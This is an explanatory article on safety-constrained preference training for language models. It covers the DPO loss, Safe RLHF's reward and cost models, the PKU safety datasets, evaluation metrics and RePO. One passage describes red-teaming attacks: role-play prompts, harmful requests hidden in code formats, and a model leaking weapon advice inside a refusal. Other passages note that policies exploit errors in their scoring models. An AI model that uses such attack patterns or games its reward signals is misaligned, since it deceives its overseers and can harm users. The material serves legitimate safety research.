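# Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback with direct preference optimisation and its variants

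## Preference pairs, safety labels and the direct preference optimisation loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. RLHF trains a separate network to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO has the same mathematical objective but uses a single loss function and a fixed set of comparisons.

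A comparison between two responses records which one a person preferred, but not whether either is dangerous. A model trained only on comparisons can learn to give good answers to questions it should not answer. The safety variants of DPO therefore add a yes-or-no safety label to each response and aim for a model that is as helpful as possible without producing harmful text. Most of them share a starting loss, a constrained optimisation problem and a family of datasets from Peking University.

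### RLHF in three steps

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution, written $\pi(y|x)$, is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions, which here are whole responses. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the response's probability is a product of many token probabilities, and its logarithm is easier to work with.

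The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on good example responses. The policy starts as the SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy should stay close to this reference during later training.

In the second step the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and a person marks one as better. The prompt, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$ together make a preference pair. A reward model, often the SFT network with a new output layer that returns one number, then learns to score winners above losers. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

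$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds. If one response scores 1 point higher, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point difference raises this to 88%. Training the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and the DPO derivation depends on this property. The model also assumes a single underlying scale of quality, so it cannot represent people who on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

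The third step trains the policy to score well without wandering off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this difference is penalised. This "KL regularisation" is used because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because a policy trained without it tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

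Generated text is discrete, so gradients cannot flow through the sampling, and practitioners usually optimise this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO needs fresh samples from the policy throughout training and several networks in memory at once. DPO was designed to avoid these computational demands and PPO's reputed instability.

### From the reward to the DPO loss

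The derivation begins from the third step's objective and asks what its perfect solution would look like. For any reward $r$, define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This takes the reference model, multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the definition into the objective for one prompt turns it into

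$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The formula also shows that the optimal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose two responses have equal probability under the reference model and rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal policy is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the better response as the worse one at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

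Knowing the answer in closed form does not make it usable, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could possibly write. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same constant, and the Bradley–Terry model looks only at the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels:

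$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fit it by maximum likelihood, as one would fit a reward model. Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far training has raised or lowered its log-probability. DPO then assigns each preference pair the loss

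$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

and minimises the average of this over the dataset.

Computing the direct preference optimisation loss requires only running two networks, the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, over text already in the dataset. The policy also serves as the reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the implied reward.

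Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this works for rewards of any form. Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Every such family of rewards has a member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but in practice PPO scores new responses as the policy changes, while DPO learns only from responses collected beforehand. If another model generated those responses, the reference model may be a poor match for them. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the data as the reference if it exists, and otherwise fine-tuning a reference model on the winning responses first. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or beat it at summarisation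 and single-turn dialogue.

### One pair, with numbers

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$. After some training, the winner of a pair has a log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of +2, and the loser has one of −3. The policy now gives the winner about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the loser about a twentieth. The scaled gap inside the loss is

$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-3)\big) = 0.5,$$

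so the implied probability that a person prefers the winner is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$.

The gradient shows what the next update does. For one pair with scaled gap $u$ it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big].$$

A step against this gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a strength that depends on the weight $\sigma(-u)$, which here is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get more weight than pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

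| State of the pair | Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | Scaled gap | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Ranked correctly | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Ranked wrongly | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Because $\beta$ is small, the loss in the middle row is still fairly high even though the odds between the two responses have moved by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Raising the implied preference to 90% would require shifting those odds by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. The shift is spread over many tokens, though, and in a response of 80 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 makes each token only about 2.5% more likely on average. With $\beta = 1$, the same two log-ratios would give a scaled gap of 5 and a weight below 0.01, so the pair would have little further effect on training. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps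 the policy closer to the reference model.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 for the winner and −8 for the loser would also give 0.47, although both responses have become less likely than they were at the start of training.

### Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with preference data using two responses to a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One refuses and warns of the legal consequences, and the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. A person who judges only how well each response does what the user asked will pick the second, while a person who judges harm will pick the first. Other dangerous requests create the same conflict, because the details that make an answer useful are usually the ones that make it harmful. The most helpful reply is therefore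 often the least safe, as *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) observes.

DPO trained on the helpfulness judgement would take the murder manual as the preferred response and the refusal as the rejected one. Each update on this pair would make the manual more likely. The loss does not distinguish a harmful preferred response from a harmless one.

The usual remedy is to treat safety as a constraint. Let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of a response, a number above zero when the response is unsafe and at or below zero when it is safe. The strict form of the problem is

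$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to } c(x,y) \le 0 \text{ for every } y \text{ the policy can produce}.$$

Under this condition no unsafe response may have positive probability. The relaxed form keeps the objective and replaces the condition with one on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \hat{C},$$

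where the experimenter chooses the threshold $\hat{C}$. Dai and colleagues write down the strict form as their real goal and then switch to the average, on the ground that reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of every possible response.

The two forms can give very different results. Suppose a policy gives a safe response with cost −2 nine times out of ten and an unsafe response with cost +8 the tenth time. Its average cost is −1, so it passes the relaxed test with a threshold of zero, even though one response in ten is seriously harmful. Very safe answers to some prompts offset dangerous answers to others. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) object to the relaxation because even small violations can carry significant risk where safety is critical. A lower threshold reduces the problem, but safe answers can still offset dangerous ones.

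The relaxed form, as Safe RLHF uses it, has a second difficulty. The method trains towards the average-cost condition, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that it gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy that condition.

No actual network satisfies the strict condition exactly, because a language model computes token probabilities with a softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero. The condition describes an ideal policy that training can approach. It also presupposes that a safe response exists. Kim and colleagues assume that for every prompt the reference model gives safe responses at least some fixed positive share of its probability, which seems a mild assumption for a model that sometimes refuses.

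The choice between the forms also determines what data a method needs. The strict condition depends only on the sign of the cost, which a yes-or-no safety label provides. Computing an average requires the magnitude of each cost, which normally comes from a cost model, a network trained to score how harmful a response is.

### Where the pairs and labels come from

Most of this work uses data from one research group at Peking University and its collaborators. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first large dataset to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. The researchers took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, mostly from a collection by the AI company Anthropic, and had them answered by Alpaca-7B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples and had little safety training. They sampled at a high temperature,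 which makes the output more random, to get varied answers to the same question.

More than 70 crowdworkers then labelled the answers in two stages. First they checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They labelled an answer "safe" only if the exchange posed no risk in any category. A refusal or a calming reply to a terrible question therefore counts as safe. In the second stage they ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Helpfulness meant clarity, quality and relevance, regardless of harm, so accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine would count as helpful.

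*BeaverTails* comes in two sizes. The smaller has 30,207 question-answer pairs, of which 57.32% are unsafe, and 30,144 comparisons on each criterion. The larger has 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, because several workers labelled the same pairs. Of these annotations, 55.36% are "unsafe". The larger set also has 361,903 comparisons on each criterion.

The repeated labelling in the larger set shows how noisy the judgements are. Workers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, on which answer was more helpful 62.39% of the time, and on which was more harmless 60.91% of the time. Random choices would agree on half of the comparisons. As a rough guide, if every worker independently found the "right" answer with the same probability, that probability would be about 90% for safety labels and 75% for helpfulness. The yes-or-no safety label is much more reliable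 than the comparisons, which is a point in favour of methods that rely on it.

For *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues followed the same scheme with 70 annotators, whom they selected from about 200 candidates with a test. Alpaca-7B wrote the first round of responses, and the partly trained models wrote the later ones. The researchers also tested whether separate questions about helpfulness and safety worked better than a single question about overall preference. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness, 66.53% on safety and 61.65% on overall preference.

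PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, from the same group, is the dataset on which Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues train and test their methods. It has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry contains a prompt, two responses, a safety label for each response, and marks showing which response is more helpful and which is safer. An experimenter can build different preference pairs from the same entry by choosing either the more helpful or the safer response as the winner.

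The full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset is much larger and newer. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference annotations. Here models also wrote most of the questions, with 63.6% coming from a 70-billion-parameter model that the group had fine-tuned on the Alpaca examples and 14.0% from a model with its refusals removed. Three smaller Alpaca-type models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, wrote the responses.

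The harm categories grew from 14 to 19, and each unsafe response also has one of three severity levels. A person can deal with minor harm alone, moderate harm calls for professional or government help, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. The DPO variants that use a yes-or-no label ignore severity, so they treat a response that teaches an insult the same as one that helps to plan a massacre.

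Twenty-eight full-time workers labelled the data with help from GPT-4, which proposed a label and an analysis that the workers could accept or correct. GPT-4 and the workers agreed 82.3% of the time. If the workers had already seen GPT-4's suggestion, that figure overstates how often the two would agree independently.

Papers report different sizes for this dataset. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes it as 83,400 entries with two responses each. That is exactly half of 166,800, probably because each pair has two sets of annotations, one that judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately and one that gives a single overall preference.

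All of these responses come from small models that readily give harmful answers, partly by design. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. Human judges found 53.08% of its responses to the study's evaluation questions harmful, so safety gains on this data are measured from a very low starting point.

### The four kinds of pair

Each pair has a helpfulness comparison and a safety label for each response, so it falls into one of four kinds. The "winner" is the more helpful response. The examples below come from the *Safe RLHF* and *PKU-SafeRLHF* papers.

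| Kind of pair | Winner | Loser | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Safe | Safe | A question about injuring people with acid: a refusal with first-aid advice beats a bare refusal |
| Mixed, safe winner | Safe | Unsafe | A question about bribing an official: advice to see a lawyer beats instructions for the bribe |
| Mixed, unsafe winner | Unsafe | Safe | The serial-killer question: a full answer beats a refusal |
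| Both unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | A question about breaking into a government database: one set of instructions beats another |

In the bribery example, annotators rated the safe response as both more helpful and more harmless, so the two judgements do not always conflict when a question is dangerous. A lawyer's number may be the better answer for a company facing a lawsuit.

When a method trains on helpfulness preferences, pairs with an unsafe winner cause harm because the loss rewards a response that the safety constraint forbids. Mixed pairs, which contain one safe and one unsafe response, already push the model in the right direction when the safe response wins. Pairs with two unsafe responses are harder to classify, because plain DPO raises the probability of one relative to the other, while the strict constraint requires both to have zero probability. SafeDPO handles these cases by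 reordering or discarding pairs before training.

Ji and colleagues required safe responses in *BeaverTails* to rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness. The harmlessness comparison on a mixed pair there therefore repeats the two safety labels. It adds information only when the labels match, as in the database example, where annotators called one set of instructions more helpful and the other less harmful.

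The share of each kind of pair determines how often plain DPO trains the model in the wrong direction. The *BeaverTails* percentages describe single responses, so they give only a rough estimate of these shares. In the smaller release, 57.32% of responses are unsafe. If the two responses in a pair were independent, about 18% of pairs would be both safe, 49% mixed and 33% both unsafe. Two answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so the true share of mixed pairs is probably lower, and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K may have different proportions. The estimate also doesn't show how many mixed pairs have a safe winner, which depends on how often annotators find the unsafe answer more helpful.

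## Safe RLHF: the reward and cost models behind the metrics

Safe RLHF addresses the constrained problem with reinforcement learning. It trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm, then trains the policy against both. The DPO variants aim to avoid these steps, but many of the papers that propose them still measure their results with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. Their reported results therefore depend on how these two models work and how often they are wrong.

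### Three rounds of annotation and training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran the same cycle three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model wrote three to six different responses to every prompt, and annotators compared them in pairs. The researchers trained a new reward model and a new cost model on these judgements, then trained the policy with PPO. Each round took about three weeks of annotation and checking, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training on eight GPUs. The annotation cost about $70,000 in total and the training equipment about $120,000.

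The annotators agreed more often when asked separately about helpfulness and safety (69.00% and 66.53%) than when asked for a single overall preference (61.65%). We would expect this if people differ in how much harm they will accept for a given amount of usefulness, because annotators answering the single question must each decide how to weigh the two. The researchers also compared a tenth of the annotations with their own judgements, and agreed with at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. However, they rejected any batch that fell below 90%, so the higher figure partly reflects their acceptance rule.

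They then trained a model with ordinary PPO on the combined preferences. This model was notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the current model by hand and added the prompts that worked, 464 in the second round and 636 in the third. Some attacks used role-play or asked for the advantages of something harmful. Others hid the request inside a format, such as a Python program that rates government officials by race, and Beaver-v1 wrote the program. Beaver-v1 also gave harmful advice within refusals. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, it declined, recommended a concealed knife or a semi-automatic gun, and declined again.

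The pair counts from these rounds confirm that two responses to the same prompt tend to be both safe or both unsafe. Of the 31,335 pairs in the first round, 41% had two safe responses, 44% had two unsafe responses and 15% were mixed. If the safety of the two responses were independent, about half of the pairs would have been mixed. By the third round, 83% of pairs had two safe responses and 11% were mixed. A method that learns about safety mainly from mixed pairs would therefore have used a small part of this data.

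### A cost model with a fixed zero

Dai and colleagues trained a standard reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, starting from LLaMA-7B, the pretrained network behind Alpaca. The cost model has the same architecture, but comparisons alone aren't enough to train it. A safety constraint requires a fixed threshold between safe and unsafe responses, and the Bradley–Terry model doesn't set one because it uses only differences between scores.

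The safety labels supply the missing line. Take a pair in which annotators judged $y_a$ more harmful than $y_b$, and let $s$ be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for this pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \underbrace{-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_a) - C(x,y_b)\big)}_{\text{ranking}} \; \underbrace{-\log \sigma\big(s_a\, C(x,y_a)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_b\, C(x,y_b)\big)}_{\text{classification}}.$$

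The ranking term raises the cost of the more harmful response relative to the other. The classification term pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Dai and colleagues show that the classification term is also a Bradley–Terry comparison. Imagine a response $y_0$ to the same prompt that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of zero. An unsafe response is more harmful than $y_0$, and the model assigns this outcome the probability

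$$P(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

For a safe response, the comparison goes the other way, with probability $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Each safety label thus adds a comparison with a hypothetical borderline response. That response has a score of zero, so zero separates safe from unsafe.

Suppose the unsafe response in a mixed pair has cost +2 and the safe one −1. The ranking term is 0.05 and the classification term 0.44, for a total loss of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.05 but raises the total to 2.18, because the safe response now has a cost of +2, which classifies it as unsafe. The classification term therefore helps keep zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses during training.

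The formula also converts a cost into the probability that an annotator would label the response unsafe. A cost of +2 corresponds to an 88% chance, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance. These probabilities are approximate because the ranking term can stretch the cost scale.

Dai and colleagues tested the cost model's loss by removing each of its two terms. Without the classification term, the first-round model correctly predicted 69.5% of harmlessness comparisons but only 55.4% of safety labels, so its scores could not be used to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. With the term, accuracy rose to 74.47% and 95.62%. The labels improved the ranking as well, perhaps because they are less noisy than the comparisons. When the researchers removed the ranking term and used a safety classifier's output as the cost, the policy's harmlessness improved far less than under the full method. A classifier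 learns whether a response is safe, but it isn't directly trained on which of two unsafe responses is worse.

### A penalty weight that changes during training

With both models in hand, Safe RLHF has to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. It uses the Lagrangian method, which turns a constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. Let $J_R$ be the policy's average reward and $J_C$ its average cost minus the threshold, so that $J_C \le 0$ means the policy meets the constraint. The problem becomes

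$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalises harm. While the policy breaks the constraint, $J_C$ is positive and the inner maximisation increases $\lambda$. Once the policy meets the constraint, $J_C$ is negative and $\lambda$ falls.

Training alternates between two updates. In the policy update, the current policy writes responses, the reward and cost models score them, and PPO adjusts the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The algorithm divides this update by $1 + \lambda$, so that a high price doesn't also mean a larger step. A per-token penalty for drifting from the reference model applies as well. The multiplier update is

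$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and a moving average of recent costs stands in for the true average. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. In the third round, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, an average cost of −1 exceeds the threshold by 2 and raises $\lambda$ to 1.08, while an average cost of −5 is 2 below the threshold and lowers $\lambda$ to 0.92. These small updates repeat throughout training.

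All this requires four networks, plus value estimates for both scores, where DPO needs two.

Dai and colleagues tested whether adjusting the weight on cost during training matters by also training policies on $R - \nu C$ with $\nu$ fixed at one of seven values (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced safety, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two more evenly but still produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

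This is weaker evidence for the adaptive multiplier than it looks. In theory, the policy that solves the average-cost problem is also the best policy for one fixed weight, the value at which $\lambda$ would settle, so a perfect optimiser with that weight would do equally well. The experiment mostly shows that the right weight is hard to guess, and the researchers tried none between 2 and 5. The adaptive multiplier still has a practical advantage, because it finds the weight without a separate training run for each candidate.

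### From 53% harmful to 2%

Dai and colleagues built a test set from prompts for 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets kept out of training, and a tenth of the attacks from each round. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to these prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

Human raters and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that the higher-scoring model's answer is preferred.

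| Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +244.91 (wins about 80%) | +363.86 (wins about 89%) |
| Harmlessness | +268.31 (wins about 82%) | +237.98 (wins about 80%) |

Both kinds of judge found large gains on both scales. The helpfulness gain is harder to interpret because much of the test set consists of requests designed to provoke harm, which makes it weaker evidence of how the model handles ordinary questions. Alpaca-7B was also a weak starting point, and three rounds of fresh human data would probably have helped many training methods.

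If training runs too long, a policy starts to exploit errors in the reward and cost models, so the researchers compared checkpoints from different stages and stopped before that happened. They chose the final models using a small human evaluation and scores from another pair of reward and cost models. They did the same for every method they compared, which is fair. But because those scores helped select the Beaver models, they are not an independent test of them, and the human labels on the full test set are better evidence.

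### The metrics that later papers took over

Dai and colleagues trained that further pair, the "unified" reward model and cost model, on balanced data from all three rounds. They wanted a quick and consistent way to compare models, since human evaluation is slow and expensive. They did not use the unified models to train the Beavers, although the training data overlaps.

Kim and colleagues use these public models to evaluate SafeDPO, and their procedure is typical. The trained policy writes one response $y_i$ to each of $n$ test prompts $x_i$, and the two networks score them all. Four numbers come out:

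| Metric | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | $\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x_i,y_i)$ | Average helpfulness, with no natural zero |
| Harmlessness score | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i C(x_i,y_i)$ | Average distance on the safe side of the line |
| Harmless ratio | Share of responses with $C(x_i,y_i) \le 0$ | How often the cost model calls a response safe |
| Rescaled helpfulness | $10 \times \dfrac{\bar r - \bar r_{\text{SFT}}}{\bar r_{\text{DPO}} - \bar r_{\text{SFT}}}$ | Mean reward, with SFT at 0 and DPO at 10 |

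The DPO model in the last row was trained only on helpfulness preferences. Kim and colleagues rescale rewards because a mean reward of 3 has no meaning on its own, while costs already have a fixed zero.

One anchor would be enough to remove the arbitrary constant. The second sets the size of a point, so every other model's score depends on the rewards of both anchors. Suppose the SFT model has a mean reward of 2, the DPO model 6 and a new model 4. The new model scores 5 out of 10. If a second DPO training run reached a mean reward of only 5, the same new model would score 6.7. Noise in an anchor therefore shifts every other score in the paper, and rescaled scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same anchor models.

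The harmlessness score and the harmless ratio can also rank models differently. A model that gives five answers, each with a cost of −1, has a perfect harmless ratio and a harmlessness score of 1. Another model could give one dangerous answer and still get a higher harmlessness score if its other four answers were safe enough.

### How often the scoring models are right

Dai and colleagues tested each reward and cost model on human judgements that it had not seen in training.

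| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: which response is more helpful | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model: which response is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model: is this response safe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The unified reward model picks the wrong response in about one pair in four, but human annotators agree with each other only 69% of the time. By the same rough calculation as for *BeaverTails*, this means that each annotator finds the "right" answer about 81% of the time, so even a perfect model would match a single annotator's choice only that often. Random errors largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of prompts, but systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers, would not.

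The harmless ratio depends on the unified cost model in the last row, which disagrees with the human label on about one response in seven. If these errors were random, a perfectly safe policy would have a measured harmless ratio of only about 86%. But Kim and colleagues report about 97% for SafeDPO with this same cost model, so the errors can't be spread evenly. They probably occur mostly near the border between safe and unsafe, where people also disagree. A plain refusal is far from that border.

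The drop from 95.62% in the first round fits this explanation. Later rounds added prompts that had already fooled the model, and answers that mixed a refusal with harmful details, which are harder to classify. The accuracy figures also come only from tests on Alpaca and Beaver responses, so they don't show how well the cost model judges responses from a model with a different style. Other judges can give quite different safety rates.

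### When the average hides a dangerous answer

Even with a perfect cost model, very safe answers can offset dangerous ones in the average. Suppose a policy answers five prompts with costs of −10, −6, −4, −1 and +12. The average is −1.8, so the policy meets a constraint with a threshold of zero, although one of the five answers is seriously harmful.

During training, this policy would cause $\lambda$ to fall, weakening the pressure to avoid harm while the worst answer was still there. The policy would fail a threshold of −3, but it could meet that threshold by lowering the cost of its safest answer from −10 to −16. This would make a refusal to one user more emphatic without helping the user who received the dangerous answer.

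Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". To show it in practice, they trained Alpaca-7B with five random seeds on prompts for which its average cost was already below zero but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF put little pressure on the model to become safer, and about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training, compared with only a few under their own method.

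### Rectified Policy Optimization

That method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with $\max(C, 0)$ before taking the average. A safe response then counts as zero, however safe it is. The five costs above become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 12, with an average of 2.4, and no change to the four safe answers can lower it. An average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero, so requiring

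$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[\max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big] = 0$$

brings back the strict constraint in a form that reinforcement learning can handle.

In each training step, RePO splits the batch by the sign of the cost. It maximises the reward for safe responses, and the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost for unsafe ones. The weight $\lambda$ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and, unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the strict one when $\lambda$ has no upper limit. In practice they cap $\lambda$ (at 15 for Alpaca-7B) to keep training under control. With any finite $\lambda$, the ideal policy still gives unsafe responses some probability, though it is small if $\lambda$ is large compared with $\beta$.

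RePO was compared with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which uses DPO to train for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. A cost model scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. GPT-4o separately judged responses to 418 prompts from other safety tests and 100 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Harmless ratio | Change in mean reward | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
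| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | – | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | −0.19 | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B (after SFT) | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | – | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B (after SFT) | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B (after SFT) | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | +2.90 | 24.95% |
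| Llama 3.2-3B (after SFT) | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 | 68.60% |

RePO had the highest safety rate on both starting models, according to both judges, with no loss of mean reward. The Safe RLHF results also show compensation on real test prompts. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF's average cost was −12.50, far below the threshold of zero, but 9% of its responses were still unsafe. On the Llama model, its average cost was −6.92, and 23% of its responses were unsafe.

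It is less clear how much of RePO's lead comes from the rectified cost. The comparison with Safe RLHF involved other differences too, although Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of that one change. For Alpaca-7B, their Safe RLHF baseline was the published Beaver-v1.0, from the first of three rounds. For the Llama model, they trained both methods themselves but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. They also scaled the reward part of RePO's objective down to a twentieth of the cost part, and they list no such scaling for Safe RLHF.

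The harmless ratios have a further problem because the cost model that scored the responses also guided RePO's training, and a policy can learn to exploit errors in its cost model. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, still rated RePO well ahead, although it judged far fewer of the responses safe than the cost model did.

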